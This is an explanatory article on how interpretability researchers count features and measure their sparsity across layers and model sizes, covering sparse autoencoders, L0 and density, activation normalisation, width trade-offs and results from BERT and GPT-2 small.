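# How the number and sparsity of features vary across layers and model sizes

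## What does it mean to count a layer's features and measure their sparsity?

In research on how neural networks work internally, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activity, such as a passage being in French or a word being a surname. A layer of a language model appears to have a very large number of features but to use only a few of them on any one word. Researchers cannot directly observe either the total number of features or the number active at once. They usually train a second, simpler network on the language model's activity and count that network's parts, so some of the terms below describe the language model and others describe the network used to measure it.

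### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer in a way that much later work has adopted. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately. Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

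That running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Its length is the same at every layer, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model therefore have about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions for them to write into.

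A question about "layer 12" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a site within the layer. For *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of measurements on Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) took activations from three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both outputs are added to it. The first two show what one layer contributes, while the residual stream contains everything available to later layers.

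### Activations as sums of features

The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector on one token, b is a constant offset, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token. Most of the f values are zero. There are two separate assumptions here, and *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) gives each a name: the linear representation hypothesis (activations are weighted sums of feature directions) and the sparsity hypothesis (only a small number of features are active on any input).

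What counts as one feature is less settled than the equation suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input or as properties that humans can understand, but tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Some representations also don't fit well into a single direction. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and it is not obvious whether to count that as one feature, two or seven.

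A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If features could not overlap at all, the residual stream of Pythia-70M could hold at most 512 of them. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

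Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single dimension. One points up and the other down, giving an activation of f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is to read a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This works unless both features are active, when they cancel to zero and the input looks as if it contains neither. If the features are independent, both are active with probability p². For two features that are each active on one token in 100, this happens on only one token in 10,000. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane behave similarly. Any one of them alone can be read back exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero.

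Superposition requires that features which share space are rarely active *together*. One way to achieve this is to make each feature rare, since independent rare features seldom coincide. But properties of text are often not independent. Legal citations and formal English, for example, appear in the same places, and two rare features that always occur together would interfere every time. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. How sparse a real language model's features would have to be is harder to determine and depends on other factors too.

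### Sparse autoencoders

A trained model comes with no list of its features, so researchers have to estimate the directions from activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group both applied to language models in the autumn of 2023. An SAE has two halves:

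encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder maps an activation x to a much longer list of numbers f, called latents, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The decoder then approximates x by summing the directions of the active latents, one column of W_dec for each, in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the sum of the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty on latent activity, scaled by a coefficient λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct activations well with most of its latents active, and the resulting directions would mean very little.

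Three variants appear throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm), a trainable stand-in for the number of active latents that has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, with no sparsity penalty.
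- A JumpReLU SAE, the type in Gemma Scope, learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

This affects measurements of sparsity. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has 32 active latents per token in every layer of every model, because the researcher chose 32. With the other two types, the researcher chooses λ and training determines the number of active latents, which can vary between tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out that getting a JumpReLU SAE to a particular sparsity takes expensive trial and error.

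Earlier papers used "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for the properties that the language model represents. Lieberum and colleagues kept "feature" for the model's properties and used "latent" for the SAE's units, because the two may not match. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, all on the same MLP layer of 512 neurons.

### The basic measures

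**Dictionary width** is the number of latents in an SAE. The researcher chooses it before training, so it limits how many features the SAE can find but doesn't estimate how many the layer has.

**L0** is the average number of latents active on one token. **Density** looks at the same activity from the side of a single latent: it is the share of tokens on which that latent is active. Averaged over all latents, density equals L0 divided by dictionary width. Take an SAE with 24,576 latents, the width of Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small as Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists it, and suppose that its L0 is 71. Then

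71 / 24,576 ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29%.

The average latent is active on roughly one token in 346. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) expresses this ratio, L0 divided by SAE width, as a percentage and calls it "active density". A second SAE with twice the width and the same L0 would have an average density of 0.14%, even with the language model unchanged.

An average of 0.29% can also come from a very uneven distribution. Suppose that 100 of the 24,576 latents are each active on 30% of tokens. Those 100 would make up 30 of the 71 active latents on a typical token, and the remaining 24,476 would each be active on an average of about 0.17% of tokens. Researchers call such frequently active units **dense latents**, though their thresholds differ. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses 10% of tokens, and others have used 1%. Dense latents are a problem for the sparsity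 hypothesis only if they reflect the model rather than a by-product of training the SAE. Sun's group tested this on one late layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace that the dense latents covered and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, which is decent evidence that the density was already in the activations.

**Dead latents**, at the other extreme, never activate. In practice this needs a cut-off, and Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses that threshold. Up to 90% of latents died in Gao's experiments without countermeasures, and even with them 7% were dead in an SAE of 16 million latents, which is more than a million. Dead latents count toward the width, so they lower the average density. If a fifth of the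 latents in the worked example were dead, the rest would have an average density of 0.36% instead of 0.29%. A latent for something that appears only once in 50 million tokens will usually be counted as dead, even though it does activate.

None of these numbers means much without some idea of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. A very low L0 is easy to get if the reconstruction is allowed to be bad. There are two standard checks:

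- **Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than ignoring the input. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus this.
- **Delta loss** is the rise in the language model's own prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations partway through the computation.

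FVU and delta loss can lead to different conclusions about reconstruction quality. In Gemma Scope, FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that a small error in the stream raises the loss more than a larger error in one layer's contribution, because the stream carries everything that later layers receive. Loss figures are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, a common scoring method gave 98.2% fidelity, but the resulting loss was about what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would reach.

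L0 and reconstruction quality trade off against each other, so researchers often train several SAEs of the same width with different sparsity settings and plot the results as a **sparsity-fidelity curve**. A single L0 value is one point on such a curve, which is one reason raw L0 values from different layers can't be compared directly.

### Many features, or many at once

The number of features in a layer does not determine their density, or vice versa. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a layer that recorded only the current token would have about 50,000 features. Exactly one would be active at a time, giving an average density of 0.002%. A layer that instead recorded general properties of the text, such as whether the current word is a noun or whether the sentence has just begun, might have only 60 features. If half of those properties applied at any given moment, 30 features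 would be active and the average density would be 50%.

Real layers presumably mix the two kinds, and the mixture could well change with depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in several families of models and used the results to propose four stages, which they warn have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. The first layers join raw tokens into words and names. The next build increasingly abstract features from context. From about the halfway point, the model turns these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Later work supports this account of the early and late layers, at least in some models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that the joining of word pieces was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and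 Deng, 2026) found that early latents in Llama-3.1-8B mostly recognise input tokens and late ones mostly promote output tokens, though Gemma 2 did not show the same clean division.

It is hard to predict how the number of active features changes with depth. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, which suggests that more features should be active in later layers. But the last layers seem to remove information that the prediction no longer needs, which would lower the number. The total number of features available to each layer could change with depth in a different way. For a token passing through a 26-layer model like Gemma 2 2B, the questions are how many features are active after layers 2, 13 and 25, how many each of those layers could have used, and whether these figures would differ in a model ten times the size.

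## Why are raw counts from different layers and models not comparable?

Training an SAE after layers 2, 13 and 25 with the same settings and comparing the L0 values would not reliably answer those questions, because the same settings affect different layers differently. With a fixed sparsity penalty, an SAE will have more active latents where the activation vectors are longer, even if nothing else has changed. With other designs, the researcher sets L0 directly. The researcher also chooses the dictionary width, which affects L0.

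### How the length of activations affects L0

The effect is easiest to see in a ReLU SAE, where the penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose that an activation consists of a few components at right angles to one another, and that the SAE has already learned their directions, each with length 1. (Researchers fix the length because training could otherwise evade the penalty by making the latents small and the directions long.) The loss then separates into one term for each component. If a component has size a and the SAE records it as f, its term is

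(a − f)² + λf

where f can't be negative. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Every component therefore comes out too small by λ/2, and any component below λ/2 disappears. The first effect is the shrinkage mentioned earlier. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE that avoids it by deciding which latents are active separately from how strong they are. The second effect is the one that determines L0.

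Suppose an activation has four components of size 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, and λ = 0.5. The threshold is 0.25, so the SAE keeps the first two, as 0.75 and 0.15, and L0 is 2. If the whole activation is multiplied by 3, the components keep the same proportions but become 3.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.15. Three of them now exceed 0.25, so L0 is 3. In general, multiplying activations by s has the same effect on L0 as dividing λ by s, because the squared error grows with s² and the penalty only with s.

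The number of dimensions can also matter. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives the threshold as λd/2, where d is the number of dimensions. The factor of d comes from averaging the squared error over dimensions instead of summing it. The SAEs in that work used a coefficient of 0.002 on Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, so the threshold was about 0.51. Reusing the training code with the same settings on Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, would raise the threshold to about 1.02.

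Lengths can differ greatly between layers of one model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the length (norm) of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over 36 layers this compounds to a factor of 4.9, so a fixed λ would be almost five times weaker at layer 41 than at layer 5. The norm grew even faster in the smallest models they tested, though in some models from the research group EleutherAI it fell across some layers.

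A longer vector doesn't have to contain more features. Each attention and MLP part of a transformer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the stream's length makes little difference to what the part computes. Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation for the growth in length, which they describe as a guess, is that a layer can't easily cancel what earlier layers wrote but can easily overshadow it by writing something slightly larger. If they are right, the stream gets longer as old information fades in relative terms, not because features accumulate.

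This problem affects SAEs that people use. Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 small SAEs mentioned earlier with a single L1 coefficient for all layers. The release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), credits Georg Lang with pointing out that this pushes less hard for sparsity in later layers. The L0 of these SAEs rises over most of the network, and the scale problem alone would produce at least part of that rise. Fengyuan Hu, who trained SAEs on several layers at once, reports L0 values of around 100 in some layers and around 10 in others.

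### What normalisation fixes

The usual remedy is to rescale the activations before training. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from a given site by one constant that made their mean squared norm 1. The raw norms varied by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without this step the team could not have reused the same penalty. After training, they folded the constant back into the SAE's weights, which changes the units but not which latents are active.

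Normalisation also makes λ easy to interpret in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each active latent adds λ to the loss, however strong it is, while leaving out a component of size a adds a² to the squared error. In the same idealised setting as before, the SAE keeps a component only if a² exceeds λ. Since the mean squared norm is 1, λ is roughly the share of it that a component must account for to be kept. One set of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B used λ = 0.0006, or 0.06%, and had an L0 of about 50.

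Layers with the same total length can still divide it differently among their components. For example, one normalised layer might have four equal components per token and another 25, so that each component accounts for 25% of the squared norm in the first layer and 4% in the second. With λ = 0.05, the SAE keeps all four components in the first layer and none in the second, so the layer with more components has the lower L0. Real penalties are much smaller and real components are unequal, so the outcome would rarely be this extreme. Still, using the same λ after normalisation penalises latents at the same rate in both layers without ensuring that the SAEs describe the layers equally well.

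Scaling each layer by a single constant is also sensitive to outliers. In many models the first token of a text has an unusually long residual vector. If one token in 1,024 were 100 times as long as the rest, it would raise the mean squared norm about elevenfold, and scaling would make every ordinary token about 3.3 times too short. Lieberum and colleagues excluded these special tokens. Gao and colleagues subtracted each vector's own mean and rescaled every activation separately to length 1, which removes differences between tokens as well as between layers. L0 values from two "normalised" collections may therefore still be based on activations scaled in different ways.

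### When L0 is a setting

A TopK SAE avoids the scale problem because it has no penalty, but its L0 is k at every layer. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, k per token on average. Individual tokens can have more or fewer than k active latents, but the researcher still sets the mean.

Penalised SAEs can work the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs on the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They replaced the earlier penalty with

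λ · (2/L\*) · (L0 − L\*)²

where L\* is a target. This rises on both sides of the target, so an SAE with too few active latents pays a cost just like one with too many. The targets for SAEs on a single layer were 10 and 100 at every layer, with 10, 50 and 150 at four selected depths, and they were the same for all five models. A graph of L0 against depth or model size from this collection would show little except those targets.

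The number of dense latents in the Gemma 3 SAEs also depends partly on how they were trained. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on frequently active latents and made it strong enough to remove every latent with a density above 10%. We therefore can't tell from the absence of dense latents in these SAEs whether the Gemma 3 models have dense features.

Even when L0 is fixed, reconstruction error can differ between layers. If two SAEs of the same width both have an L0 of 100, but the FVU is 0.10 in one layer and 0.25 in the other, then the second layer is harder to describe with 100 active latents. To know whether lowering its FVU to 0.10 would take 150 active latents or 1,000, we need to know how quickly the error falls as L0 rises.

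### The trade-off between width and L0

Gao and colleagues measured this for one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. They trained TopK SAEs with different widths n and different numbers of active latents k, and fitted a formula to the normalised error, which is the same as FVU:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on n, so widening the SAE can't bring the total below it. For a million latents and k = 32, the exponents are −1.84 and −1.61, which gives 0.158 + 0.199 = 0.357. The table gives this and three other cases.

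| Latents (n) | Active (k) | Part that falls with width | Floor | Normalised error | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.0032% |
| 16 million | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0002% |
| 1 million | 83 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.0083% |
| 1 million | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.0128% |

Making the SAE 16 times as wide reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.30. Making k four times as large at the original width reduces it more, to 0.28. The SAEs in the two middle rows have the same error, so by this measure they describe the layer equally well, even though one has 32 active latents per token and the other has 83, and their average densities differ by a factor of about 40.

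Extra width also helps more when k is larger. By the same formula, doubling the number of latents cuts the first part of the error by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. An SAE with k = 32 would need about 70 million latents to match the error of one with a million latents and k = 128, well beyond the widths that Gao and colleagues trained.

A wider SAE can reach the same error with fewer active latents because each one carries more information. Specifying one latent out of a million takes about 20 bits, while specifying one out of 16 million takes 24. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors between SAEs of different widths is unfair. In the extreme case they describe, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but would reveal nothing about how the activations are built.

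The formula applies only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. It also describes a single layer, and there is no reason to expect the same constants elsewhere. The source of the floor is unclear, though Gao and colleagues suggest that activations might contain noise or other structure that sparse sums of directions don't capture.

### Why width doesn't settle the number of features

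It is hard to find the number of features by making SAEs wider until the new latents stop being useful. The first difficulty is feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a wider SAE. For example, Bricken and colleagues had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a wider SAE it became three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. We can't tell from the latents alone whether the layer has one base64 feature or three.

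*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests most directly what the additional latents in a wider SAE do. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, then inserted latents from a wider SAE one at a time into a narrower one. Reconstruction improved if the latent added information the narrow SAE lacked, and got worse if the latent duplicated information already there. They found many latents of both kinds. Narrow SAEs therefore miss features, but wider SAEs also use part of their extra capacity to describe the same information in finer pieces.

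Some of these finer pieces appear to be combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can have six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though the model uses six features. L0 halves and the number of latents rises by half, with no change in the model. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task.

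Features with more than one dimension could distort the count much further. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is arguably one feature. The SAEs kept lowering their loss by using dozens of latents, each covering a short arc. The researchers then simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data that contained one such feature and many ordinary ones. Under some assumptions, most of the latents went to the single continuous feature, and the SAE found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in language models. When their artificial features also varied in strength, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

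The main evidence on the other side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that, if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, wider SAEs trained with a suitable L0 should recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. Features found by a narrow SAE should therefore also appear in all wider ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five wider SAEs, where a close match is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

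Peng and colleagues also found cases in which splitting reversed. With 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the nearest equivalent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. With 131,072, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the specific ones. The gaps at 2,048 also disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from setting L0 too low, in which case it isn't evidence against a true set of features.

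Peng and colleagues' work seriously challenges the view that width is arbitrary, but it doesn't provide a count. The general and specific latents were both present only at the largest widths tested, so the tests don't show where the list of features would end. The theory assumes that a fixed set of features exists, and two models behaved as it predicts. Embedding models may also differ from the residual stream of a model that predicts the next token, which Peng and colleagues list as a natural next test. For now, a statement such as "this layer has 100,000 features" needs to include the width and L0.

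### Is there a correct L0?

If splitting depends on L0, it helps to know the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is one for a given SAE and dataset, and that most published SAEs are below it. They started with artificial data containing 50 known features, of which 11 were active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, though many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

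The mixing happens because features are correlated. An SAE with too few active latents to represent everything can lower its error by adding a little of one feature's direction to the latents for features that tend to occur with it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed the decoder to the true directions and allowed only five active latents, the squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned mixtures. A sparsity-fidelity curve would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one.

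The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers proposed an indirect test. Latents that mix the same underlying features should have similar decoder directions, so the test looks for the L0 at which the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions is lowest. On the artificial data, that L0 was 11. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point were also the best at sparse probing, which means predicting a known property of the text from a few latents. By comparison, many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

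In principle, researchers could use this test to measure the best L0 for each layer and compare the results, but it isn't precise enough yet. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. At layer 12, the similarity was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, so the best L0 also depends on the type of SAE. A single L0 may not suit every latent in a layer either, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

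On the artificial data, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs settled close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. If the same thing happened in language models, a range of λ over which L0 barely changes would be a sign of the right L0.

### Fairer comparisons

Until there is a reliable way to find the right L0, the best option is to compare layers at the same reconstruction quality, using SAEs of the same type and width and reading L0 off each layer's sparsity-fidelity curve at a fixed FVU. If one layer's curve reaches an FVU of 0.2 at an L0 of 30 and another's reaches it at 75, the second layer needs two and a half times as many active latents for the same accuracy. The overall length of the activations doesn't affect this comparison, since FVU is a ratio, and the method works for both TopK and penalised SAEs.

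The whole curve is more informative than any one point on it because it shows whether one layer needs more latents at every FVU. If so, the ranking is secure for that width, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of FVU. Repeating the comparison at several widths also helps, because a layer with a very large number of features will be harder to reconstruct with 16,000 latents than a layer with few. Its higher L0 could reflect the larger number of features instead of more of them being active at once.

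The text has to match as well. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens, then rose quickly, and in the residual stream kept rising more slowly after that. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and Gemma Scope's evaluation used 1,024, so the shorter passages would contain a larger share of these easy early tokens. Subject matter also makes a difference. Gemma Scope's delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

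When SAEs are matched on dictionary size and FVU, L0 is best understood as the number of directions needed to describe a layer to a given accuracy. This can differ from the number of true features active because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show, an SAE can reach a given FVU with fewer latents by learning mixtures of features. L0 measured this way can still be compared across layers and models.

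The alternative is to compare L0 at equal delta loss, which counts only errors that affect the model's predictions. Delta loss is also hard to compare between models, because a rise of 0.1 is more serious for a model whose loss was already low. Some researchers therefore divide delta loss by the rise in loss from deleting the activations. Within one model, the effect of an error depends on the layer, because an error after layer 2 passes through every remaining layer, which may amplify or correct it, while an error after the last layer only affects the final scores.

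FVU and delta loss can rank layers differently because features that account for much of the variance don't always have much effect on the prediction. For example, one layer might have a single feature that accounts for 90% of the variance but barely affects the prediction, while another has 20 equally important features that account for 5% each. At an FVU of 0.1, the first layer needs one active latent and the second needs 18. If the prediction depends on 40 small features in the first layer's remaining 10% of variance, matching on delta loss could easily reverse the order.

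Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs show a mild case of this. The last layer has a lower FVU than the one before it (0.067 against 0.089), but replacing its activations gives a worse prediction loss (3.57 against 3.52). The last layer's L0 is 59, compared with 54 for the layer before, and would have to be lowered to match that layer's FVU but raised to match its loss.

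## How many features are active per token at each depth?

In several language models, the number of active features per token seems to rise over the early layers and fall towards the end. There is good evidence for the rise in GPT-2 small, but the fall is harder to establish. In two newer sets of measurements, the layers hardest to describe come well before the middle.

### Sparse coding in small BERT models

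Mingyang Deng, Lucas Tao and Joe Benton measured sparsity at every layer of four small BERT models for *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. BERT is a 2018 model from Google that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The researchers used sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE that has no encoder. It searches for a dictionary of directions, and for the strength of each direction on each token, that together minimise

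squared error + λ × (sum of strengths)

The search alternates between two steps. First it holds the strengths fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. Then it holds the directions fixed and chooses the strengths for each activation greedily. It finds the direction that matches best, records its strength minus λ/2, subtracts that contribution from the activation, and repeats until no direction has a strength above λ/2. With a fixed λ, the number of directions used has the same scale problem as the L0 of a ReLU SAE.

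Deng and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that ignored the overall length of the activations. They proposed the normalised loss:

normalised loss = (squared error + λ × sum of strengths) / (λ × largest strength)

with averages taken over tokens. If the reconstruction is perfect, the error disappears, λ cancels, and what remains is the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. Ten equally strong features give a value of 10. One strong feature and nine that are a tenth as strong give 1.9. The normalised loss is therefore a count in which weak features count for less, with an added charge for anything the features fail to reconstruct.

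If the activations and λ both triple, every term in the normalised loss becomes nine times as large, so the ratio doesn't change. It barely changes even if λ stays fixed. With λ = 0.5, the activation from the earlier example, with components of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, has an L0 of 2 and a normalised loss of 0.6175/0.375, or 1.65. Tripling the activation raises L0 to 3, but the normalised loss is 2.235/1.375, or 1.63. This stability matters because it wasn't practical for the team to tune λ separately for each BERT layer.

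To check the measure, the researchers generated artificial activations with 256 dimensions from 1,024 random feature directions. Each activation was the sum of a few of these directions, with strengths between 0 and 1, plus some noise. Since the strengths averaged one half, they took half the number of active features as the correct answer. The normalised loss matched this closely up to about 20, equivalent to about 40 active features, and then levelled off, so it can't be used to distinguish fairly dense layers from very dense ones above that point. L0 overestimated the answer, partly because it counts weak features the same as strong ones.

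The results held with half or twice the noise, with a dictionary twice as large (up to a value of about 16), and with 2,048 true features instead of 1,024 (up to about 32). They were worse in 64 dimensions, where activations with 20 active features were hard to tell apart from data with no sparse structure. Deng and colleagues warn that the measure may fail if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the sum of features then starts to look like Gaussian noise. Their tests went up to eight features per dimension, and a real model might have many more.

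They also tested the measure for false positives by running it on three kinds of data that aren't sparse sums of directions: Gaussian noise, noise in which some vectors are extremely long, and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. The normalised loss clearly separated all three from sparse data. L0 didn't distinguish the noise with very long vectors from sparse data, and the loss without normalisation didn't distinguish the Gaussian noise.

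The first real activations tested were token embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and TinyStories, a family of very small models trained on simple stories. Token embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up before any layer runs. In every model, the embeddings had a much lower normalised loss than Gaussian noise, within the range where the measure had worked on artificial data. Models with larger embeddings had more active features per token, but the number grew more slowly than the embedding size. Even at this stage, a token's embedding contains more than one feature. In GPT-2, for example, the three strongest directions for "physics" corresponded to physical sciences, fields of study and astronomy.

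To compare layers, Deng and colleagues ran the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and used a dictionary for each layer with 16 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Sparsity decreased over the following layers and increased again in the last ones, though all layers counted as sparse by this measure. They suggest that the models first detect more and more high-level features and then keep only what is needed for the prediction.

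The reconstructions explained at least 98% of the variance in every layer, so this is fairly close to comparing layers at equal quality. However, the λ used for the final measurements was very small, between 0.0027 and 0.01. Dividing by such a small number gives a lot of weight to the unexplained variance, so differences in it between layers could affect the result. The researchers also calculated the sum of strengths divided by the largest strength, which leaves out the error, and found a similar pattern. The four models used different values of λ, so comparing layers within a model is safer than comparing the models.

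A bigger limitation is that the models are small. BERT Tiny has only two layers and BERT Medium has eight, so there are few layers in which to see a rise and a fall.

### How much of GPT-2 small's rise is real?

Joseph Bloom trained SAEs at 12 depths of GPT-2 small on 300 million tokens of web text. All have 24,576 latents and use the same L1 coefficient of 0.00008. They read the residual stream as it enters each layer, so layer 0 is the embedding. The figures below come from the table in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The last column shows GPT-2's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The normal loss is about 3.3.

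| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Latents alive | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 98.07% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.61 | 94.90% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 93.90% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 |
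| 8 | 65.47 | 92.57% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 91.12% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

L0 rises almost sixfold between layers 0 and 9. The fixed penalty, which is weaker where activations are longer, probably accounts for some of this. But the variance explained falls at every step from layer 0 to layer 9, as Bloom also noticed, whereas a weaker penalty should improve the reconstruction because the extra latents add detail.

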